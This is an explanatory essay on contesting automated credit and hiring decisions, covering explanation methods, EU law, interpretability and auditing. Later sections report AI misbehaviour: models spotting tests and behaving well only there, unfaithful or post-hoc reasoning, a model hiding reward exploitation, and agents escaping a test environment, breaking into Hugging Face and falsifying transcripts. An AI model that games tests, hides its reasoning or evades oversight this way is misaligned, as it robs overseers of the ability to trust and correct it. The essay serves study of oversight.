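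The 30% is a lower bound on the chance that a model drawn at random is wrong about Ana. It does not measure the chance that her own refusal was wrong. The bank's model makes the same decision as the seven that refuse her. Those seven are either all right or all wrong, and the theorem does not establish which is more likely.

Disagreement between the models is therefore a better reason for a human review than for automatic approval. A review is most useful when the ten estimates vary widely, say from 20% to 80%, because the bank then knows little about people like Ana and more information could help. If they all fall between 45% and 55%, the models consistently rate her as a borderline case. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants how much the models' estimates differ, and to choose the models at random without looking at the applicant's details. Otherwise a bank could pick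 ten models whose estimates support the decision it prefers.

*A wrong record.* Suppose the bank recorded a namesake's missed payment as Ana's. Her corrected score is 0.5 + 2.4 − 1.2 − 1.0 = +0.7, or about 67%, and she passes. She has to prove what the correct entry is and show that it changes the decision. The theorem assumes that the model decides correctly when its data are correct, and a bank that relies on the model every day can hardly deny that. If the bank had instead recorded her income as €30,000 when she earned €31,000, correcting the entry would raise her score only to −0.22, which is still too low to pass.

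So Ana needs to see her record and run the model on a limited number of inputs she chooses. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access.

A person can contest a decision with facts the model never considered. Ana may have missed both payments because her bankrupt employer stopped paying her, and she may since have found a permanent job. The bank's three inputs cannot record these facts. Freiesleben and colleagues compare such facts to the drafts and notes that a student accused of cheating can show her professor. They consider this the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because it bears on whether the decision is wrong about the person.

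A bank that makes the best possible use of its information will provably not make more mistakes on average if it considers additional facts. But this assumes that the bank knows those facts about everyone and knows how to weigh them. Ana will mention only the facts that help her, and the bank may have no data on borrowers whose employers went bankrupt. She has to persuade an employee, who has to guess how much her story changes the risk.

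### What EU law already gives her

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles Ana to all three kinds of evidence if the decision was fully automated. Her right to give her view would cover new facts, and her right to an explanation would cover what-if access and how much equally good models disagree about her. They also cite recital 71, under which companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

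The legal case is strongest for letting a customer check her record, because the Court of Justice has confirmed that she can check her personal data. It is also good for letting her present new facts, although a bank that must hear her view does not have to accept it. Her right to test what-if cases is less certain, because the Court suggested that a company might explain a decision by varying the data, but not that the customer could choose the variations. The claim about disagreeing models is the weakest, because recitals are not binding and the Court required the company to explain the procedure it had actually applied, not other models it could have used.

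Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would be expensive and might expose trade secrets. They reply that the right to contest a decision could become meaningless without such evidence. They also argue that a firm that cannot support challenges should ask whether to automate the decision at all.

### Knowing what to ask

What-if access helps Ana only if she knows which inputs to change. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To challenge a rejection, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would then have to show that his illness had lowered the result but did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the claim about his work, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

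A counterfactual gives a person stronger grounds for contesting a decision if it involves a characteristic the law forbids an employer to consider. An applicant who would have been hired if he were white does not need to show that the model's prediction was wrong. Huang and Grote would let him rely on this counterfactual even if the model would also have accepted him with one more year of experience, which a program might treat as a smaller change. However, there may be many combinations of characteristics to check. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same CV. Three such characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

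Explanations can also lead people to the missing facts that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual explanation tells him that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation can help him see that his thalassaemia matters, although he would need some medical knowledge to make the connection, and it does not prove the prediction wrong.

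Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask a model several questions of their own, with help from case workers who know the law, the field and earlier disputes. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are not the cheap solution they seemed to be. For mistakes in a record, they recommend the simpler step of showing people the record and asking whether it is right.

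*Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly proposes a right to test decisions with changed inputs and use the results in an appeal before anyone goes to court. But in all six cases about online platforms that it examines, the challenge failed on points of legal doctrine even though the algorithm received full scrutiny, so access to a model is of little use to someone who has no legal claim.

### Reasons that the bank can defend

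Even with a correct record and unlimited questions, Ana might not learn why two missed payments should outweigh a steady income. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that consumers need this kind of justification and that a technical explanation cannot replace it. He borrows a distinction from philosophy between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). Górski notes that Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions but still cannot justify a judgment merely by stating that an expert decided the matter. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to justify its decision with more than the score.

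His justification would set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. Ana's bank might write: "You missed two payments last year. Our policy is to refuse applicants with two missed payments unless their income is at least twice their debt, because our records show that those without that income often default. You earn €30,000 and owe €20,000." She could then dispute the payments, the policy or the evidence behind it.

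Selbst and Barocas recommend justifying the rules themselves by recording how developers arrived at them, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they faced. Such records would be the best defence of the midnight rule. They could show that the bank had been careful, for instance by testing the rule on later borrowers and checking whether it mainly affected shift workers, but they could not show that the rule was fair.

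Górski bases his view on the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. He calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction". This fits with the legal experts who struggled with SHAP's charts and wanted to know whether a refusal was justified. But his remedy is not enough on its own, because a persuasive argument for refusing Ana would satisfy neither the directive nor the GDPR if it left out what the model did.

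### Reasons written after the decision

A justification may also be false in a way that Ana cannot see. Suppose the bank's network also uses postcodes and refused her because of hers. An employee then looks through her file and writes a letter about her missed payments. Every sentence in the letter could be true, and the missed payments could even be a good reason to refuse her, but the letter would not give the actual reason for the refusal.

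Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and think policymakers should openly face the choice between accuracy and a readable model. They are criticizing explanations of opaque models, but the criticism applies even more strongly to a justification by someone who never looked at how the model behaved. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications from the case data and the results of explanation methods. He acknowledges that they sometimes invent facts, and he would guide them with rules written by experts. This could reduce errors, but it could also make a convincing reason for any refusal very easy to produce.

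A loan officer who sees the network's score first can still be sincere in the way the law expects of judges if she then reads Ana's file, applies the bank's policy and is free to approve the loan. An employee whose job is to defend whatever the network produces cannot be sincere in that way.

Ana's case worker could also test the letter by removing both missed payments and running the network again. If the network still refuses Ana, something else was enough for a refusal, and the bank has to say what it was. If it now approves her, the missed payments did matter, but her postcode may have mattered too, so the case worker should change that as well. The bank's justification gives Ana something to argue about, but she still needs an explanation of the model to check that the bank is being honest.

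### Arguments that people can answer

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, want AI systems to present arguments that people can answer, in place of lists of features. They build on the work of Phan Minh Dung, who represented a dispute as a diagram in which arrows show which arguments attack which. An argument is acceptable only if every argument that attacks it fails. Ana's dispute might look like this:

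- Bank 1: Ana missed two payments, so we should refuse her.
- Ana 1: One of those payments belongs to someone else. (Attacks Bank 1.)
- Bank 2: The credit register lists both under her name. (Attacks Ana 1.)
- Ana 2: One entry has a different date of birth. (Attacks Bank 2.)

Nothing attacks Ana's second argument, so it stands and defeats the bank's second argument. Her first argument then stands too, and the bank's case for refusing her fails. If the bank later shows that a clerk mistyped the date, it can add that as an argument, and the result reverses.

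Some versions also rank the values behind the arguments. The diagram shows the ranking, but someone still has to choose it. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a customer who demands a refund for a payment he did not authorise. His bank replies that he was careless with his login details. They assume that the court puts customer protection first, so the customer wins. If the court put due diligence first, the argument about his carelessness would defeat his claim.

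Prajescu and Confalonieri treat the side with the larger set of acceptable arguments as the winner. In Dung's theory the number of arguments does not matter, and it should not matter in law either, because a party could then win by adding more. They wrote all their examples by hand and did not test the method on judges or litigants. If a program attached such arguments to a neural network, the arguments would raise the same doubt about honesty as the bank's letter. The method seems better suited to a review, where Ana and a loan officer could use the diagram to see which points remain in dispute.

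### When the policy is the problem

Some people cannot successfully contest a decision even with good evidence, because the system treated them as its designers intended. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a system at CAF, the French family benefits agency. The system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. Its model is a logistic regression, the same readable type as Ana's formula. Civil society groups have accused the system of discriminating against marginalised people.

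The researchers asked the experts to advise a fictional claimant whom the system had flagged. One replied that the claimant "doesn't stand a chance", because the indicators were biased against people like her and she could do little about them. Several thought individual explanations and appeals would achieve little until the agency changed its policy. They saw more promise in collective action, such as class actions and campaigns, which can challenge a pattern across many decisions. An explanation of the whole system is more useful for that purpose than an explanation of one case.

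The experts also distinguished going to court from other channels, such as mediation or an ombudsperson. One warned that if the agency explained its decisions properly, requests and complaints would overwhelm it. The study included no interviews with benefit claimants, so it does not show which of these channels they would use.

Public bodies can also face legitimate limits on what they may reveal. *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* (2024) argues that explanations can help litigants challenge profiling systems in the courts, but that technical opacity, concerns about integrity and other people's rights can prevent a court from providing those explanations. It recommends technical and organisational measures before and during development so that people can contest these systems.

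Collective action would suit Marta, the accountant whom the hiring filter rejected. Her expert can show that the filter denied her an interview because of her career gap, but the employer could call that a single unlucky result. A trade union with access to 5,000 applications could show whether the filter does the same to women in general.

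## Looking inside large language models

Suppose Marta's employer replaces its filter with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model takes in her CV and covering letter and writes a paragraph advising against an interview. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step.

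Methods designed for tables work poorly on large language models. SHAP compared Ana's three items with an average applicant's, but there is no average for the 212th word of a CV. Even if an expert invented one, a 600-word CV has 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of words to reveal. LIME needs a number to approximate. The expert could use the probability that the paragraph begins with "Reject", but that would explain only one word, and the rest of the paragraph depends partly on what the model has already written. Neither method shows what the model did with the words. If the dates around Marta's career gap mattered most, for example, neither would show whether the model had linked them to motherhood or to out-of-date skills.

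Counterfactual tests carry over better to language models. The expert can still fill the gap and see whether the advice changes, though he has to repeat the test because the model usually picks tokens partly at random. This can show that the gap mattered, but not what the model inferred from it. To find that out, researchers have to study the model's internal calculations, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Developers can't simply look up the answer, and Anthropic admits in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

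### Finding features and tracing paths

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, which represent it as long lists of numbers called activations. Examining the model's units one by one rarely helps, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over several units.

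Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network to copy the output of the original's units while using as few of its own as possible. Training looks for the lowest value of

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × w × a)

In the first sum, y is the output of those units in one layer and ŷ is the copy, so the sum measures copying errors. In the second sum, a is how strongly one of the new units responds and w is the size of its outgoing weights. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, at a rate set by c, this sum roughly counts the units in use. A larger λ gives fewer active units but a worse copy.

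The new units are called features. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, has 30 million features, but only around a hundred respond to any one token. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, for example. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that make it respond most strongly. Since the label is a guess, they test it by turning the feature up or down in the original model and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

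They also trace how features affect one another. For a given prompt, the influence of feature s on a later feature t is

how strongly s responds × the weight linking s to t

and these influences add up to the total input of t, much as income, debt and missed payments add up to Ana's score. Drawn as points and arrows, they form an "attribution graph". Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. It typically cuts the number of points to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

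### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly added "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. They investigated in four steps:

1. They labelled the features that had responded and grouped related ones, such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
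2. They drew the graph. "Dallas" led to "Texas", "capital" led to "say a capital", and the two paths met at "say Austin". A weaker set of arrows ran straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", like a memorised shortcut.
3. They turned groups down in the original model. With "Dallas" turned down, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. With "say a capital" turned down, it gave words that were not capitals.
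4. They replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last step is the most convincing, because we would not expect a model that had only memorised the sentence to name California's capital. The model identified the state as a step towards its answer, although it also used the shortcut.

Even this graph leaves much of the model unexplained, including how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, a process called attention. The copy is also imperfect. In tests on a smaller model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts. Researchers add corrections for each prompt to make the results match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the copy may still compute the answer differently. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their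 graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes.

In Marta's case, an expert would look for a path from the dates on her CV to a "career gap" feature, and from there to the advice against her. If he weakened that feature and the advice changed, he would have evidence of what the model had inferred, without altering her CV. But each graph explains only one token of the model's output, and her rejection is a paragraph based on two documents.

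### The model's own account

Asking a model for its reasons is much easier than tracing its computation, but its explanation can differ from what it did. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph showed a different process. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The model had learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and had separately learned its own way of adding during training.

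If Marta's employer asks the model why it rejected her, the model may likewise give a reason that people often give for rejecting accountants. Such answers may have some value, since a study from October 2025, listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found evidence that models can report on some of their internal states. But a fluent answer is not enough to show that the model did so in her case.

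Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards because the answer can depend on the reasoning, but it can still mislead. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the graph showed that the model worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then presented that value as a step in its calculation. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the graph.

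Researchers usually measure how often this happens by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version that uses small Llama and Gemma models. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The usual test then counts the model's reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

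*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of models' reasoning was as low as 25% in a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested several families of models whose weights anyone can download and found higher rates, but the result depended on the grading method. A language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a largely automatic text search gave 82.6%. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people.

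*Lie to Me* also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that a user sees. Three models showed the widest gaps:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the gaps between them are too wide for that to matter much. Someone with a right to an explanation should therefore ask for the written reasoning as well as the answer, and the employer would need to have kept that reasoning.

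*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short account always leaves something out, and a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. This is a fair criticism of the test as a general measure of honesty. In a discrimination case, though, leaving out the decisive factor is the problem, as with the bank's letter that did not mention Ana's postcode. These studies used planted hints and quiz questions, so none of them shows how often a hiring model would leave out the decisive factor.

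Written reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, Astra uses a technique that lets it do some reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

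### Internal analysis in system cards

Developers have begun to use internal analysis when deciding whether a model is safe to release. They describe some of this work in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that they publish with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used attribution graphs, features and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

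The Opus 4.6 audit also used a newer tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy describes a list of activations in ordinary language, and the other rebuilds the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are accurate, which is harder to achieve if the description leaves out something important. Its descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing that it did so.

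The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle learn misleading wording that still allows accurate rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic used a similar tool to examine Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card, warns that the tool may invent things and says that the auditors relied on concepts it mentioned consistently. The auditors also used a program to select training records in which certain features responded unusually strongly, and found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 also draws on analysis of the model's internals.

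An earlier audit shows what this can add to ordinary tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at detecting tests and behaved well in them. When the auditors weakened the internal pattern linked to detecting a test, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. A regulator who saw only the 0% would have been badly misled, although the 8% comes from an altered model and doesn't reliably predict how the real one behaves in use.

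### What a court or regulator could use today

An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators still depend on written records. AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

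The investigators could not run the main model, and the published reports mention no analysis of its activations. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. That is partly right, but he also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who say that most existing techniques struggle with long tasks of this kind. As with Marta's first filter, no method helps unless someone has preserved the exact version of the model. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) conclude more broadly from that summer's incidents that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

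If a litigant offered an attribution graph in a US federal court, the expert would have to show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable. Nobody has established an error rate for graphs of hiring decisions, and the finding that graphs give satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts doesn't provide one. An expert who turned a feature down and changed the result would have a stronger case, because the court could see the effect. But the expert should first try the simpler test of changing the CV. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should compare their methods with simple alternatives, and cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled models better than internal methods did. Internal analysis is most useful where changing the input can't answer the question, for instance when a model behaves differently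 during testing.

Another obstacle is that most methods need the model's weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private. If Marta's employer only rents the model over the internet, it could not give her expert the weights. Orgad and colleagues add that auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system that non-experts can follow, whereas much research explains how a model predicts a single next token.

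### Finding a mechanism and proving that none exists

Someone seeking compensation needs to show that a certain mechanism exists, and one path through the model, confirmed by experiment, could be enough. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model may want to know that it contains no mechanism for deceiving users or giving women lower scores. That is much harder to show, because it is a claim about everything in the model and every input it might receive.

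Suppose a regulator thinks there is a chance p that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an audit would detect such a mechanism with probability d. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

If p is 10% and the audit detects 30% of such mechanisms, a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.2%. An audit that detects 99% would lower it to about 0.1%. In practice nobody knows the detection rate d, because nobody has a list of the mechanisms that audits miss. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their own method failed to find a problem, this would count only slightly against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

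Researchers can estimate d by planting a mechanism and seeing whether an audit finds it. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known faults in the automatic scoring system used to train it, and not to reveal this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these faults that was active in all 100 chats they tried, but in only one case when they presented the same short texts outside a chat. When they turned down this and related features, the chance that the model would add an unwanted rhyme to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

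However, they knew what they were looking for, and a regulator would not. Even then, one fault had more than one cause. The model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, including for soup, and most of this tendency came through paths that did not involve those features, so an auditor who stopped at the features would have missed the stronger cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the text-description tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

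Attribution graphs also show only the features that were active. When a disguised request led Claude 3.5 Haiku to start giving instructions for a bomb, the graph could not show why the model had not refused at once. Lindsey and colleagues had to form a hypothesis and test it separately. Lawyers often need to explain this kind of omission, such as a chatbot's failure to warn someone about a dangerous dose.

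Orgad and colleagues write that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "currently largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models", whose weights anyone can download. A regulator therefore should not accept "we looked inside and found nothing" as proof of safety. It could reasonably ask what the developer looked for and how often the same method has found faults that others planted.

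### How complete the picture may become

Orgad and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss the field, since the models it studies have existed in their current form for only about five years. The tools have improved quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers by estimating how small changes there would affect what comes later. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the lens revealed a small set of concepts that models use in multi-step reasoning, such as "Texas" as the step between Dallas and Austin. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had reported in *Circuits Updates* a version that found such steps more reliably, though they call the result preliminary.

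The complexity of the models is the strongest reason to expect that we will understand them only partly. Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple answers had a vast number of causes, and any account short enough to read left most of them out. A complete graph of the causes of Marta's rejection might be accurate but no more useful to her than the printout of weights.

Two leading teams have also changed their research priorities. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety within 18 months. It now works on catching misbehaviour that models do not reveal in writing and on finding the causes of incidents. These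 decisions make full understanding unlikely to arrive soon, though they don't prove it is impossible. Lawmakers writing rules for language models now should expect experts to be able to explain some outputs well and others hardly at all.

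## Testing, logging and auditing as a substitute for understanding

If experts can explain some of a model's outputs well and others hardly at all, lawmakers could stop asking for explanations and ask instead for validation, which is evidence from tests that a system works reliably. Ana's bank would then have to show how often its network is wrong, and about whom, but not how it arrives at a score.

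### The case for validation

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators have focused too much on explanations. Explanations of opaque models are often unreliable, and a misleading one can make people trust bad advice without checking it. Testing measures results, so it works on systems too complicated to explain, and it often costs less. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after release, using publicly funded datasets and computing power so that small firms can take part. They would also make developers pay for the harm caused by failures, so that developers have a reason to test thoroughly even if nobody can explain the model.

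They sort systems by whether they work reliably and whether people can understand them:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A linear formula that forecasts how much stock a warehouse needs | A medical diagnostic network that has passed thorough tests |
| Not valid, or not yet | A points card that a bank has never tried on new borrowers | A credit-scoring network trained on incomplete or biased data |

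The points card belongs in the cell that Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel call "pre-valid". They would let developers try out such systems under lighter rules and a regulator's supervision, but not use them for high-stakes decisions. They consider the bottom right cell the most dangerous and would sometimes ban systems in it.

The grid shows that a rule can be easy to follow and still be wrong about most people. But a system can move between cells even if nobody changes it. A network that predicted defaults well in good years may fail in a recession. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also don't say how few errors are few enough. They want validation to cover fairness and legal compliance as well as accuracy, so people would still have to argue about which errors matter most. They accept that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity", and would still require explanations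 where these are affordable and useful.

### The comparison with medicines

Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works, but not how it works. The US regulator approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it steadies a patient's mood. People had taken aspirin for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making certain chemicals involved in pain. If the law accepts drugs without an explanation of how they work, it seems odd to require one for a model used in lending decisions.

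The comparison shows that people can know that something works without knowing why. It fits Jonas's insulin pump well but Ana's loan less well, because with the pump, the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit, and his blood sugar shows within hours whether a dose was right.

A drug trial compares patients given the drug with patients given a placebo or another treatment, whereas a bank sees only whether the people it accepted repaid. Lithium also has the same chemistry as it did in 1970, but borrowers' circumstances change with the economy and banks retrain their models. And a patient can usually refuse a drug, or stop taking it if she feels worse, while Ana cannot opt out of the bank's model if she wants its loan.

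The comparison also leaves out the explanation Ana is owed as an individual. A network that classifies 80% of applicants correctly may be a good choice for the bank, but that figure doesn't explain why the bank refused her.

The law does sometimes act against a person based on a reading from a device she does not understand. A driver who fails a breath test, for example, need not know how the sensor works. But a legislature has set the limit and can defend it, and a second test can check whether her reading that night was correct. Nobody can check Ana's 43% this way, because it describes how often people like her repay. Validation therefore works best when a system measures a fact and an openly adopted rule determines what follows from it.

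### What tests could show about Ana's lender

Developers usually test a model on past cases that they kept out of its training, and a bank should take these cases from a later year than the training data. *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, lists other evidence that a system works, such as compliance with technical standards, studies of its effects after launch and independent comparisons with rival systems. It warns that a system can alter the results used to judge it. If police send more officers to an area because a program predicts crime there, they will probably find more crime.

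A single error rate can hide a lot. Suppose the bank lends to everyone who applies in one month, 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and later compares what happened with what the network would have decided:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 700 | 700 |
| Repaid, but the network would have refused them | 70 (10%) | 140 (20%) |
| Defaulted | 300 | 300 |
| Defaulted, but the network would have approved them | 130 (43%) | 60 (20%) |
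| All mistakes | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

Among applicants who would repay a loan, the network is twice as likely to turn down a woman as a man, and among those who would default, it is more than twice as likely to approve a man as a woman. A bank that published only the network's accuracy would still seem to treat men and women equally, because the network is right about 80% of each group.

The choice of measure can decide whether the bank passes an audit. Under a 1978 rule of thumb in American employment law, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The network would approve 620 women and 760 men, a ratio of 0.82, so it would pass. An auditor who compared refusals among people who repaid would fail it on the same data.

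The results would help Ana show that the bank has a problem. Of the 380 women the network would refuse, 140 (about 37%) would have repaid. But she could not learn from the results whether she is one of the 140, or what causes the gap.

Such a test is also expensive. If a repaid loan earns €1,000 and a default costs €4,000, lending to the 620 people the network would have refused loses the bank €1.43 million. Lending to a random tenth of them would lose about €143,000 but give rougher estimates. Small groups are hard to test however much the bank spends. If the network wrongly refused 5 out of 50 creditworthy applicants from one minority and 10 out of 50 from another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

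The bank also has to know who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex, though there are exceptions, including for mortgages. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, but the AI Act lets firms use it under strict conditions to detect bias.

An auditor who uses paired inputs doesn't have to wait for repayments. The auditor submits two applications that differ in one trait and compares the answers. Economists have long used this method on people. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names got one reply for about every 10 sent, compared with one for about every 15 with Black-sounding names.

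The method works even better on software than on recruiters, because the bank's network has no memory of earlier applications, whereas a recruiter who receives thousands of similar CVs will notice. An auditor could take 2,000 real files, replace every postcode with one from a poorer district, and count the changed decisions. If 90 approvals became refusals and only five refusals became approvals, the network would be penalising applicants for living in that district. This test applies the operation behind Ana's counterfactual explanation to many people, so it can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see.

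An auditor needs both paired tests and group comparisons, because paired tests can miss disparities that group comparisons reveal. Marta's filter could ignore sex and still penalise career gaps, and the bank's network might likewise give part-time income less weight. The network would then pass a paired test on sex but still turn away creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men.

### Monitoring and logs

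A test before release covers only the conditions at that time. To monitor the network in use, the bank can group borrowers by their estimated chance of repayment and check how many repaid. If only 60% of those with an estimate of 70% repaid, the network's estimates have become too high. The bank finds this out late, because many borrowers take months or years to fall behind on payments.

Changes in the inputs show up sooner. If a credit agency's software update starts attaching people's records to their namesakes, the average number of missed payments will jump within days. But the bank would not notice a single mix-up, such as one in Ana's file, because it hardly affects the average.

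The bank needs a log to investigate an individual decision later. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system operates. This requirement will apply to lending and recruitment systems from December 2027. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from physical features, such as face recognition systems. It does not expressly require a credit system to record the model version or the cut-off. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, while banks keep them with the records that financial law requires.

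A good log for Ana's application would record the data the network received, the version that scored her, her score, the cut-off and the name of anyone who reviewed the result. Her expert could then rerun the right version, which Marta's expert could not do, but the log would not show why the network gave her 43%.

Logs can also show whether a human really took part in a decision, which matters a great deal under the GDPR. Suppose a loan officer confirmed 300 refusals in one afternoon, spent about eight seconds on each and overruled none. The bank could hardly claim that she had decided for herself. Ana could not learn this from even an accurate explanation of the network, because it concerns what the officer did.

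### Who does the checking

In *Transparency*, a chapter of his book on AI regulation, Chesterman (2021) objects that laws that rely on explaining adverse decisions after the event work only if people know they have been harmed. Ana knows that the bank refused her, but someone who was never shown an advertisement for a cheaper loan has no decision to complain about. Chesterman would add impact assessments, audits and an ombudsperson, who can look for harm before anyone complains.

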